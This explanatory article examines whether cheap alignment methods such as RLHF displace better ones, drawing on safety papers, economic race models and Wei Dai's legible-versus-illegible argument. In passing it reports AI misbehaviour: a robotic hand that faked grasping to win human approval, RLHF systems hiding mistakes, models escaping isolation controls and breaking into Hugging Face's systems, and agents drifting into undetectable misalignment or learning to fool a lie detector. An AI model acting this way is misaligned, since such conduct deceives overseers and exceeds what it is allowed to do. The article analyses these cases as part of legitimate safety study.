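# Good-enough alignment methods and whether they crowd out better ones

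## What the concern claims

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act as their developers intend. Some alignment methods are quick to apply and work well on behaviour that a developer can check. Others may work in more of the cases that matter, but they need years of research or make the system slower or less capable. Some AI safety researchers worry that once an easier method works tolerably, developers will settle for it, leaving the better one unfinished or unused. Other researchers think that the easier methods lead to better ones, or that they are sufficient as they stand.

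Suppose a company is about to release an AI agent that handles customer records. In testing, the agent sometimes gives confidential details to people who word their requests cleverly. The company has a training method that takes two weeks and removes every leak its tests can find. It also employs a small team who want two more years to work on a different method that would also prevent the leaks the tests miss. The company uses the two-week method, finds no more leaks in testing, and releases the agent. The managers may then keep paying the team to continue its work, or they may move the team to the next product. The team may also finish on schedule and find that nobody wants to pay for the switch to its method.

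A gap of this kind between tested and untested behaviour does occur. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained agents to copy either a safe teacher, which did its task while avoiding or coping with risks, or an unsafe teacher, which simply did the task. One experiment used a simulated quadcopter, and another used a language model doing tasks in customer-management software. On the training tasks, both teachers were about equally easy to copy. On new tasks, the agents found the safe teacher considerably harder to copy. The researchers also proved that, for a simple class of control problems, the best safe action in many cases changes more sharply from one task to the next than the best action without safety requirements, which makes it harder to learn from a limited set of examples. They conclude that more training on a subset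 of tasks may not be enough and that the field needs a fundamentally different approach. They suggest learning descriptions of tasks and safety requirements that make the relation between the two simpler, but they don't offer a finished method, so their work is better evidence of how good-enough methods fail than of whether a better one exists.

### Three claims

Stated carefully, the concern combines three claims:

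1. The cheap method is inadequate in some of the cases that matter.
2. A better method is attainable, given a realistic amount of time and money.
3. The cheap method causes substitution: because it exists, there is less work on the better method, or less use of it, than there would otherwise have been.

The concern holds only if all of these claims are true. If the cheap method is adequate, and the agent leaks nothing outside the tests either, a company that disbands its team has saved two years of salaries and lost nothing. If no better method is attainable, because the research would fail or take fifteen years, the cheap method hasn't displaced a usable alternative, and giving it up would bring back the leaks with nothing in exchange. If the company would have funded the team no better without the two-week method, there is still a real safety problem, but discouraging cheap methods won't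 fix it.

The concern is easy to overrate because all three of its parts must be true. Someone who is 70% confident of inadequacy, 70% confident of attainability given inadequacy, and 70% confident of substitution given both should put only about one chance in three on the whole. The evidence is also uneven. A single bad failure outside the tests is strong evidence of inadequacy. Substitution is harder to show, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the good-enough method. Spending on the better method could rise every year despite substitution, if it would otherwise have risen faster, and it could fall for reasons unrelated to the good-enough method.

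Even if all three claims hold, developers may still have been right to use the good-enough method, depending on how long it delays the better one. Using it is probably worthwhile if it delays the better method by a month and makes products safer for two years, but it is a very bad choice if the delay lasts until after an irreversible accident.

### The methods in dispute

In most of these arguments, the good-enough method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. After its initial training on web text, a language model tends to continue a text rather than answer a question. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives two models the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model with no further training completes the sentence, then adds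 stray facts about other politicians and the calendar. The model that has also had RLHF and related training names George W. Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. RLHF has three steps. People compare pairs of outputs and mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs get high scores from the reward model. In the notation of Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, slightly simplified, the last step maximises the expected value of r(x) + λ(x), where x is an output, r(x) is its score from the reward model, and λ(x) is a correction that can, for instance, penalise the model for drifting too far from its starting point. Since r(x) estimates human approval, a bad output that looks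 good scores as well as a good one.

Casper and colleagues sort the known faults of RLHF into tractable ones, which better practice could repair, and fundamental ones, which would take a method that is no longer RLHF. Among the fundamental faults they count the inability of people to judge difficult work. In one experiment they cite, evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries that a model had written. Another example comes from robotics, where people rated a robotic hand's attempts to grasp an object from flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move into the line of sight between the viewer and the object, because on screen this looked the same as reaching for it. (They class this particular fault, a lack of information, as tractable.)

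This is good evidence that RLHF alone is inadequate for work that people cannot check, but weaker evidence that the methods developers use now are inadequate. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer training process that also includes training on example answers and on problems with checkable solutions, so a claim of inadequacy in 2026 has to be about the whole process. He also notes that RLHF costs far more than training on example answers. It is cheap only compared with methods that nobody has yet made work at full scale.

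Most of those methods are called scalable oversight, meaning ways to help people judge AI work that they could not judge unaided. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) frames the problem as whether an overseer with limited resources can still evaluate and steer a more capable system. Three well-known proposals use AI systems to extend human judgement. In debate, AI systems argue against each other and narrow a hard question to a point of disagreement small enough for a limited judge to settle. Recursive reward modelling builds a hierarchy of reward models that supervise one another, with human judgement at its base. Iterated amplification combines many copies of a model that imitates people into a more capable system, in the hope that the combination stays as safe as its parts.

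There is little evidence yet on whether any of these is attainable. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), researchers had not yet evaluated amplification or recursive reward modelling on realistic tasks. Debate had helped judges when the AI systems had information that the judge lacked, but had helped very little otherwise. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical and considers it premature to rank oversight methods for agents in commercial use. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight protocols across four games. Debate did best at a given gap in strength between the overseer and the overseen system, but every protocol succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. This record could mean either that the better method does not work or that developers have neglected it because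 of RLHF.

The third term is the alignment tax, which is what a developer gives up in time, money or performance by using an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. Developers have more reason to leave a method unused when its tax is high. Researchers usually measure the loss in performance. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), strengthening alignment in one seven-billion-parameter model lowered its score on a set of school mathematics problems from 82.2 to 65.5 and raised its score on a test of truthfulness from 56.4 to 61.1. In a second model of similar size, the same change lowered the mathematics score by only about two points. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) notes that RLHF also makes a model's outputs less varied, a loss that such scores can miss.

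Any single figure for the tax is losses minus gains. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) tracked individual grammar questions and found that after training beyond the initial stage, a model gets some wrong that it used to get right, and others right that it used to get wrong. The share lost ranged from 8.0% in the languages with the most resources to 25.4% in those with few or none, so a tax that looks small on average can be large for some users. The two years that the team in the example wanted are also part of the tax, though benchmarks don't measure them.

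### Two complaints that resemble it

People often confuse the concern with the complaint that developers spend too little on safety. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* is one essay in this vein, and *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) makes the related point that alignment is improving, but not fast enough to match the rising stakes. Both could be right even if no good-enough method had displaced a better one. A company pays for its safety research, but much of the benefit goes to other people, and competitors may gain ground in the meantime. Those pressures would hold down the budget for the better method even if nobody had invented a cheaper one. In the example, if the team would not have got its two years even had the two-week method failed, then the company has underinvested and the two-week method is not to blame.

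Another complaint is that companies present ordinary product work as safety work. In *What just happened?*, an essay of August 2026, Richard Ngo, a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, recalls an OpenAI colleague making the case for WebGPT, a project to let language models browse the internet, as alignment research, roughly on the grounds that a model which can look things up will be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project, and WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Ngo also describes a line of work on stopping models from producing offensive or embarrassing text, which he less charitably calls "brand safety". This is one participant's account, and a hostile one, but if it is accurate, the label drew people away from harder problems. That could have happened even if WebGPT had done nothing for honesty, whereas substitution requires an easy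 method that works well enough to satisfy somebody.

The distinction is hard to draw when product work does remove some bad behaviour, as RLHF plainly does, but it matters because the remedies differ. More money would help with underinvestment, and honest labels would help with product work presented as alignment work. Neither would necessarily help a team whose managers sincerely believe the problem has gone away.

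### Where the concern has come up, and who rejects it

The concern took shape in disputes over RLHF. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, published in January 2023, Christiano defended his work on the method between 2017 and 2020 against arguments that such research had done more harm than good. *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem* later argued that RLHF both speeds up AI and "covers up misalignment". In November 2025, Wei Dai extended the worry beyond RLHF in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, arguing that solving the problems leaders can see may hasten the release of systems with other problems that remain hidden from them. Ngo's 2026 essay charges that the method RLHF was supposed to lead to never arrived.

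The concern does not seem to have a settled name. Dai suspected that someone had already made his argument and asked readers for citations. The terms he proposed, "legible" and "illegible", describe kinds of problems, not the effect of a good-enough method on a better one.

Opponents of the concern reject different parts of it. On the stepping-stone view, the good-enough method makes the better one more likely or earlier instead of replacing it. Dai summarises Christiano as arguing that work on aligning current models may be a prerequisite for harder problems, because it builds the knowledge and skills they need. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* describes AI companies as having a similar plan, while accepting that RLHF will not scale indefinitely. Their plan is to push methods like it as far as possible, then use smarter AI systems to help people supervise and to help with alignment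 research. Someone who holds this view can agree that RLHF is inadequate, and the view makes most sense for people who do, because they think a better method is needed.

The other view denies that current methods are inadequate. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports two cases of growing confidence. Researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw no point in further speculative alignment work and thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment. These changes of mind carry some weight because they come from informed people, but they are not measurements, and the article argues against their conclusions.

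*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* fits neither camp neatly. It argues that current alignment is not good enough, but that progress will come from many rounds of experiment on honesty, monitoring and instruction following, with more computing power behind each, rather than from one clever idea. If that is right, there may be a long series of improvements rather than a separate better method for RLHF to displace. The dispute would then be over whether success with the early improvements makes developers more or less likely to pay for the later ones.

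## How a cheap method lowers the return on a better one

Economists have studied a similar question about ordinary inventions since 1962, when Kenneth Arrow asked whether a monopolist or a firm in a competitive industry gains more from a new production process. He found that the monopolist gains less. Richard Gilbert explains why in a 2006 survey, *Where Are We in the Competition-Innovation Debate?* A firm's incentive to innovate is the profit it can earn if it invests in research, minus the profit it would earn if it didn't. A monopolist that innovates gives up the profit from its old process, so it gains only the difference between the new profit and the old. A competitive firm has little or no such profit to lose. Jean Tirole called this weakening of the incentive the replacement effect.

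Suppose a monopolist earns 10 a year from its old process and would earn 15 from a new one, a gain of 5. An outsider who patented the new process would have to compete with the old one and might earn only 8, still more than the monopolist's gain of 5. In Arrow's model, the outsider always gains more than the monopolist from a cost-saving process, provided the outsider earns nothing at present and the inventor can keep others from copying the process.

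Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that the threat of a rival can reverse this. In their model, a monopolist and an outsider compete for one patent, and whoever spends more on research gets it. If the monopolist would earn 15 by winning and 3 by losing, winning is worth 12 to it, while the outsider would still pay no more than 8. The monopolist can outbid the outsider because the two would earn only 11 in total if they competed, less than the 15 the monopolist would earn alone.

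Gilbert lists several assumptions that the reversal depends on, including that the biggest spender is almost certain to win and that an entrant has no other way into the market. In *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, Salant (1982) pointed out that the reversal also fails if firms can sell their patents, because the more efficient researcher then always wins. In *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, Reinganum (1984) made the outcome of research uncertain and found that the monopolist invests less than its challenger, as Arrow's reasoning would suggest. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2017) fitted a model to data on hard disk drive makers from 1981 to 1998. He found that the established firms had strong reasons to pre-empt entrants and a substantial cost advantage over them, but that reluctance to undercut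 their own products still explained at least 57% of the gap in innovation between them and the entrants.

An AI developer with a cheap alignment method is in much the same position as Arrow's monopolist. It can already sell its product, so a better method is worth only the further failures it would prevent. Gilbert and Newbery's monopolist also invests to keep a competitor from getting a profitable process. That motive applies less well to AI developers, because a safer alignment method provides it only if customers would pay for the difference and competitors couldn't copy the method. The better method is also usually slower. A firm wins a patent race by getting the new technology first, but an AI developer that waits for a better alignment method may lose to a rival that doesn't.

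### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. A developer earns 40 by deploying an AI system. If the system fails badly, the developer loses 100 and society, including the developer, loses 1,000. The chance of failure is 50% with no alignment method, 10% with a cheap method that costs nothing, and 1% with a better method that costs 20, mostly in delay. For simplicity, society's only benefit from deployment is the developer's 40.

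| What the developer does | Developer's expected payoff | Society's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Stays out of the market | 0 | 0 |
| Deploys with no method | 40 − 50 = −10 | 40 − 500 = −460 |
| Deploys with the cheap method | 40 − 10 = 30 | 40 − 100 = −60 |
| Deploys with the better method | 40 − 1 − 20 = 19 | 40 − 10 − 20 = 10 |

If the cheap method doesn't exist, the developer builds the better one and gets 19, which is more than it would get by staying out, and society gets 10. If the cheap method exists, the developer chooses it and gets 30, while society loses 60. The cheap method therefore makes the developer better off by 11 and society worse off by 70.

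The developer knows both failure rates and makes no mistake by declining the upgrade. Without the cheap method, it needed the better one to enter the market. Once it has the cheap method, paying 20 for the better one would cut its expected losses by only 9, from 10 to 1. The same upgrade would save society 90. In general, the developer upgrades only if the reduction in the chance of failure, multiplied by its own loss from a failure, exceeds the price of the better method. Here, a failure would have to cost it more than about 222 (20 ÷ 0.09).

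The harm the cheap method does depends on how often it fails. If it failed more than 21% of the time, the developer would ignore it and build the better method anyway. If it failed less than 3% of the time, society would be better off with it than with the better method, given what the better method costs. Between those rates the cheap method does harm, and it does the most harm near 21%. At a 20% failure rate, it is just good enough for the developer to choose it, and society loses 160. Improving the cheap method from a 25% failure rate to 20% therefore does a great deal of harm in this example, because the developer then gives up on the better method. Once developers are using the cheap method, further improvements to it only help.

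Real alignment methods can require only a small change to training and reduce capabilities only slightly. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained language models from scratch on text that included about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well. When the models were given written scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option, the share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. The average score on seven capability tests fell by at most four percentage points. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of this training gave most of the benefit, so a developer could apply the method to a model it already had.

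Those percentages are not failure rates in deployment, and Tice and colleagues recommend the method as a complement to later training. When they gave all their models the same later training and an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the treated model chose the misaligned option 9% of the time and the ordinary model chose it 34% of the time. A developer that can add a better method on top of a cheap one doesn't have to discard anything to upgrade. But it still has to pay for the upgrade, and the cheap method has still reduced what the upgrade is worth.

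### What the developer would have done otherwise

Now suppose that the better method cannot be ready in time and the developer would lose 15 by staying out of the market, perhaps because its customers would go elsewhere. Without the cheap method, the developer deploys with no protection, because it then loses only 10. Society loses 460 in that case, but only 60 if the cheap method is available. The cheap method therefore benefits society by 400, whereas it did harm of 70 in the first case. Society would still be better off if the developer stayed out.

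A cheap method can also do harm when the better method is unavailable and the developer loses nothing by staying out. The developer then waits if it has no cheap method and deploys if it has one, so the cheap method leaves society worse off by 60. This harm is not substitution in the sense of the original concern, because there was no better method to displace.

Whether the cheap method helps therefore depends on what the developer would have done without it. Let q be the probability that it would have built the better method, and suppose it would otherwise have deployed with no protection. The average effect of the cheap method is then −70q + 400(1 − q), which is positive if q is below about 85%. The inputs are invented, so the exact figure means little. But the gap between no method and a cheap one will often be larger than the gap between a cheap method and a better one, because the cheap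 method removes most of the failures. Someone who expects AI companies to release their systems regardless should therefore need strong evidence of substitution before opposing a cheap method, and much more than someone who thinks the companies would have waited.

### Races between developers

The example takes the losses from delay and from staying out as given. In practice, both depend on what rivals do, and researchers have used several economic models to study how.

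An early model of an AI race is by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. Firms race to build a transformative AI system, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner then avoids disaster with a probability equal to the level of safety it chose. Each firm can raise its chance of winning by cutting safety, which encourages the others to do the same. People seem to respond to this kind of pressure in the laboratory too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often.

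Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied what happens to safety when computing power becomes cheaper. In their model each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of the total performance of all developers. In slightly simplified notation, the two activities follow these rules:

- performance: p = B × y^β, where y is the computing power spent on performance
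- safety: s = A × x^α ÷ p^θ, where x is the computing power spent on safety and s is the odds of avoiding a disaster

The constants A and B are the developer's productivity in each activity, and α and β give the returns to spending more. The important parameter is θ, which measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises.

If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by c, its safety odds change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). Cheaper computing power therefore makes identical developers safer when θ is below α/β and less safe when θ is above it. When α = β = 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. If a developer then buys four times as much computing power and splits it as before, its safety odds rise by about 41% when θ is 0.5 and fall by about 29% when θ is 1.5. Jensen and colleagues could not solve the full model algebraically, so they checked their claims by computer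 at many parameter values and describe them as robust observations, not proofs.

This is only indirect evidence about cheap alignment methods, because cheaper computing power helps with performance as well as safety. A cheap alignment method mainly makes safety easier, which is closer to a rise in A. Jensen and colleagues do consider developers who disagree about A. A developer who thinks A is high believes safety takes little investment. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the two developers disagree enough, a subsidy does more for safety when it goes to the one who thinks safety is hard. In this model, a cheap method that raised developers' confidence more than it raised actual safety would probably reduce their safety spending, though Jensen and colleagues don't test that case.

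They also find that the effect of close competition on safety depends on θ. When θ is fairly high, evenly matched developers cut corners, and subsidizing the stronger one can improve safety by easing the pressure on it. When θ is low and either developer can cause a disaster, widening the gap reduces safety because the weaker one cuts corners to keep up. A modest subsidy for a single developer can therefore make things worse, but a large enough one makes a safe outcome almost certain, because nobody else can compete and the developer can be careful without losing. This last result assumes that developers value performance only as a way to win.

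Delay makes up most of the cost of the better method in the invented example. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) focuses on delay, using a model in which three companies choose how much computing power to devote to making AI more capable while safety knowledge builds up over time. When the companies race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule chosen to serve all three, they take 69 months, and the probability is 4.1%.

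Each company races partly because it bears only some of the extra risk it creates, and partly because arriving early improves its odds of winning the commercial prize. At the racing pace, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. If only impatience and the shared risk mattered, a company would accept that delay for any reduction above 0.0075. The contest for the prize accounts for the gap between the two figures. Gan did not measure the contest's strength, but set it so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research, and took the 75% from another group's worked example. The result therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race.

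In Gan's model, forcing every company to raise the safety share of its computing power from 5% to 25% lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%. Gan assumes diminishing returns, so five times the safety computing power produces safety knowledge only about 1.6 times as fast, and the companies still leave little time for it to build up. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 among six technology companies, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so Gan doubts that it will slow the race. If a better alignment method mainly needs time, a larger budget may not be enough to finish it. However, the companies in this model don't choose between alignment methods, so it cannot show whether a cheap one displaces a better one.

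### Whether rising stakes restore the incentive

The replacement effect may persist as AI systems become more powerful. Failures would cost more, but a more powerful system is probably also more costly to delay, which raises the cost of the better method. In the invented example, if only the developer's loss from a failure triples, to 300, the cheap method yields 10 and the better one 17, so the developer upgrades. If the cost of the better method also triples, to 60, the developer keeps the cheap method, because a failure would have to cost it about 667 before it upgraded.

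Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a very large catastrophe may not deter a developer if everyone suffers it equally. Two players are racing to deploy an advanced AI system worth V to whoever deploys first. Deployment costs I, and the system is safe with probability π. If it isn't, both players lose D. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

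- for the player who deploys first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the player who waits: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Each player prefers to go first as soon as V exceeds I/π. With I = 10 and π = 0.9, that threshold is about 11, whether D, the loss from a catastrophe, is 1,000 or a million. A player who deployed only when the expected payoff was above zero would wait until V reached about 122 if D were 1,000, and far longer if D were a million. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", and it widens as D grows.

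The algebra is right, but it assumes that the rival will deploy anyway, with the same chance of failure. Higher stakes give a developer a reason to let its rival go first if it expects the rival to use a safer method, and a reason to hurry if it expects the rival to be less careful. Tan calls the second case the "saviour's trap" and reads public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples of it. Choosing between methods is also different from choosing when to deploy. A developer far enough ahead to finish the better method and still deploy first reduces its expected loss by upgrading, so D doesn't cancel for that developer. The upgrade no longer protects against that loss if it takes so long that a less careful rival deploys first.

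In other models, higher stakes do more to restrain competitors. Tan describes work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the loss from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since their players decide before the race begins. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms keep adjusting their pace while a safety threshold rises steadily, and going beyond the threshold exposes both to disaster. The outcome depends on the disaster risk, the speed of safety progress and the firms' continuing profits. Racing is the only equilibrium when these are low, a slower pace is the only one when they are high, and either can happen in between.

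The results probably disagree because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other's restraint, while Tan's players make a single decision in which waiting achieves nothing. When firms can respond, restraint depends a good deal on trust. In an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms could end all future risk by stopping and still keep the profits from what they had already built. They raced until disaster struck when they had little trust that the other firm was rational, but with high trust, two rational firms became very unlikely to race forever. In the later model, hidden capabilities also made a slower pace harder to sustain. Rising stakes may therefore restore the incentive to wait for a better method when developers can see what their rivals are doing and expect them to wait too. There is much less reason to expect this without those conditions.

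### Making the developer pay

Liability avoids Tan's cancellation because it falls only on the developer that deploys. An extra penalty for deploying an unsafe system raises the value at which that developer is willing to go first. Tan calculates that in a two-player, winner-takes-all race, the penalty would have to be 2D to make the developer wait as long as society would want, because each player loses D in a catastrophe. Tan accepts that nobody could put up that much money against a global catastrophe, but notes that a smaller penalty would still help. Sharing the prize instead reduces the reward for going first, and if the second player received half of the prize, neither player would gain by going first.

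In the invented example, liability could make the upgrade worthwhile again if the developer faced a loss of about 222, less than a quarter of the harm to society. That figure rises as the cheap method improves. If the cheap method failed 5% of the time, the developer would have to face a loss of 500 before it chose the better one. A company also cannot lose more than it owns, so one with assets of 150 would keep the cheap method even if a court could order it to pay the full 1,000.

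Liability can also change whether the cheap method does good or harm, because the method is most valuable where nothing else prevents reckless deployment. In the case where the better method wasn't ready and staying out cost 15, the cheap method helped because the developer would otherwise have deployed unprotected. But if a failure cost the developer between 110 and 550, the developer would stay out without the cheap method and deploy with it, and society would lose 60.

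Tan's proposal deals with the problem of collecting the money by requiring developers to post it before deployment, in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond. A developer that deployed without independent safety certification would forfeit the money, even if nothing went wrong. This gives developers a reason to get certified, but it encourages them to choose the better method only if the certifier can tell a system that fails 10% of the time from one that fails 1% of the time. If the cheap method already passes the certifier's tests, the developer gets its money back and has no more reason to upgrade than before.

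## How visible fixes can hide remaining faults

The developer in the invented example knew how often each method failed, and kept the cheap one because it was profitable. Real developers rarely know these failure rates and have only the faults their tests and staff have found to go on. After fixing those, they may release a system with other faults that nobody has noticed or managed to explain to the people in charge.

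Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* distinguishes legible problems from illegible ones, or roughly, visible from hidden. Company leaders and policymakers can understand a legible problem, so they are unlikely to deploy an AI system while it looks unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a blind spot that many people share. When readers asked for examples, Dai said that at most companies the visible problems include models that help terrorists build biological weapons or announce a wish to wipe out humanity. He had left examples of hidden problems out of the essay because he expected most readers to dismiss them as unreal, though he later published a list.

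His argument has three steps:

1. Leaders hold back deployment while the problems they can see look unsolved.
2. Solving those problems therefore brings deployment forward.
3. Hidden problems don't hold anything up, so researchers have less time to solve them before deployment.

Dai concludes that for someone worried about existential risk, working on highly visible problems has low or even negative value, much like making AI more capable. Making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for the solution.

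Suppose a visible problem will take four years to solve and a hidden one will take six. The company deploys once the visible problem is solved, in year four, which is two years too early. If extra researchers help to solve the visible problem in three years, the company deploys three years too early. If those researchers instead convince the leaders that the hidden problem is real, the company waits until year six. Dai criticises the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns the public about AI risk, on similar grounds. He thinks it focuses too much on the danger of misaligned AI taking over. A breakthrough in alignment would then remove the public's reason for caution while other problems remained.

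The second step holds only if the visible problem is what is delaying deployment. If the company also needs four years to make its system capable enough to sell, solving the visible problem in three doesn't change the release date. One commenter thought this was the usual case. He argued that Anthropic would be very unlikely to delay a model because of weaknesses in its specification, the document describing how the model should behave, so improving the specification makes the model safer without making it arrive sooner. Dai answered a related objection by limiting his claim to problems that are "actually likely to gate deployment". With that limit, the argument holds, but a researcher has to know which problem is delaying deployment before concluding that work on it does harm.

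Working on a visible problem also doesn't always solve it. Another commenter cited research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. If defences keep failing, the research strengthens the case for caution.

### Whether leaders hold back

Several commenters rejected the first step. One noted that xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", and that about a week later the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Another expected competition to push companies into deploying a system even after someone had shown leaders a 20% chance of catastrophic problems. A third pointed out that software companies have released products early and repaired them later since applications moved from discs to servers. One participant replied that current models aren't that dangerous, so we can learn little from a company's willingness to release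 them about what it would do with a dangerous one.

Events in 2026 were a better test of the first step. During internal security evaluations in July, OpenAI's models escaped the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies and governments to "pace the frontier", and that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, thought warning shots like the July attack had made agreements between American companies more viable.

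But the step Amodei promised to take unilaterally was letting outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, not slowing down. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* records a dispute over the company's conduct. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, noted that it had dropped its commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei noted that it had delayed its model Mythos. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* is harsher about OpenAI. It says that the safety report for the company's Astra model is full of alarming findings, and that the report's lead writer has since resigned, saying AI companies aren't nearly careful enough. Leaders seem to react to problems they can see, but not reliably.

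That may be enough for Dai, since his argument doesn't require leaders to halt. If a visible problem would delay deployment by two months on average, solving it takes up to two months away from work on hidden problems. That lost time should be weighed against the harm the visible problem would do in systems that companies released anyway. The less leaders hold back, the less time a fix takes away and the more harm it prevents, so doubts about the first step also strengthen the ordinary case for fixing the problems that can be fixed.

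The third step depends on when the useful work on hidden problems gets done. One commenter argued that safety research is most valuable just before AI becomes dangerous, because researchers can then run experiments on the problem itself, and that problems tend to get easier to solve as they become more visible. If most of the progress comes in the last year before deployment, earlier deployment makes that year come sooner but doesn't remove it. Another commenter suggested leaving many of the philosophical problems until after human-level AI arrives, provided that it accepts correction. He conceded Dai's objection that somebody would have to decide when and how to correct it.

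People also disagree about whether hidden problems stay hidden. One reader found the core of Dai's argument in a 2023 talk by the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris on what technical work would help a company about to deploy a transformative system. According to this reader, many people who work on current models expect the remaining problems to become obvious as AI improves, so they want to have solutions ready by then. Dai is more pessimistic, especially about philosophical problems. The July attack fits the optimistic view because it made a fault in AI agents very hard to ignore, but we can learn much less from it about faults that cause no incident until it is too late to fix them.

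### Whether the fix itself does damage

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected to the form of Dai's argument. He distrusts any claim that people shouldn't make a plainly good change because others will respond badly. He said the stock reply to such claims is that "good things are good", though he didn't fully endorse it. Dai answered that the case against making AI more capable has the same form, because a capable system does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it. Wentworth replied that capabilities research is different because it builds the dangerous thing directly. His suspicion is a good reason to demand evidence about how leaders respond, but it doesn't justify assuming they won't respond.

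Wentworth worries that people often solve visible problems in ways that make hidden ones worse, and his main example is RLHF. A system trained for human approval can learn to conceal its mistakes, like the robotic hand that only appeared to grasp an object. If he is right, patient leaders wouldn't help much, because their company could wait ten years and still have a system with more hidden faults than it started with.

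In a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, Westover, Khandelwal and their coauthors describe one way this could happen. AI agents drift out of alignment as they keep learning, and developers correct the ones they catch. The ones they miss stay misaligned, so undetectable misalignment gradually becomes more common. If each round of updates turned 1% of the sound agents into undetectably misaligned ones, about 40% would be misaligned after 50 rounds. The detectable faults would be gone by then, and the developer's tests would show steady improvement.

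There is some evidence against this. In *Alignment will happen by default* (2025), Adrià Garriga-Alonso describes an experiment by Cundy and Gleave, who built a lie detector that uses a model's internal activity and then trained the model to pass it. The model's rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%, even though the researchers never updated the detector, which suggests that the model did not mainly learn to fool it. This is encouraging, but the researchers could measure the drop only because they had a separate way of knowing which statements were lies, and nobody has such a check for a hidden fault. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, warned in the discussion of his essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that training against the only signal of misalignment risks making that signal unreliable.

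Dai also anticipated Christiano's stepping-stone argument, that solving visible problems such as aligning current models is a prerequisite for solving hidden ones such as aligning much stronger models. Dai would dispute how much the later work depends on the earlier, and how promising the later work is. He would also ask whether some problems are even less visible than aligning stronger models, and so safer and more valuable to work on. Christiano's argument can succeed even if all three of Dai's steps are true. If work on a visible problem brings deployment forward by one year and the solution to the hidden problem forward by two, the solution arrives a year earlier relative to deployment.

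### When customers cannot tell the methods apart

Customers can also be unable to see which faults remain. George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* describes the effect of this in the used car market. A car's owner knows whether it is sound, but buyers don't, so they offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them, which lowers the average quality of the cars for sale, and the price falls again. In one of Akerlof's models, nobody sells a car at any price, even though every buyer values every car at one and a half times what its owner does.

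Suppose an AI agent is worth 100 to a customer if it never fails, and a failure costs the customer 200. Developers can use a weak method, with a 15% chance of failure, or a sound one, with a 2% chance. These numbers are also invented.

| | Weak method | Sound method |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's expected loss from failure | 30 | 4 |
| What the agent is worth to the customer | 70 | 96 |
| What the agent costs the developer | 50 | 72 |

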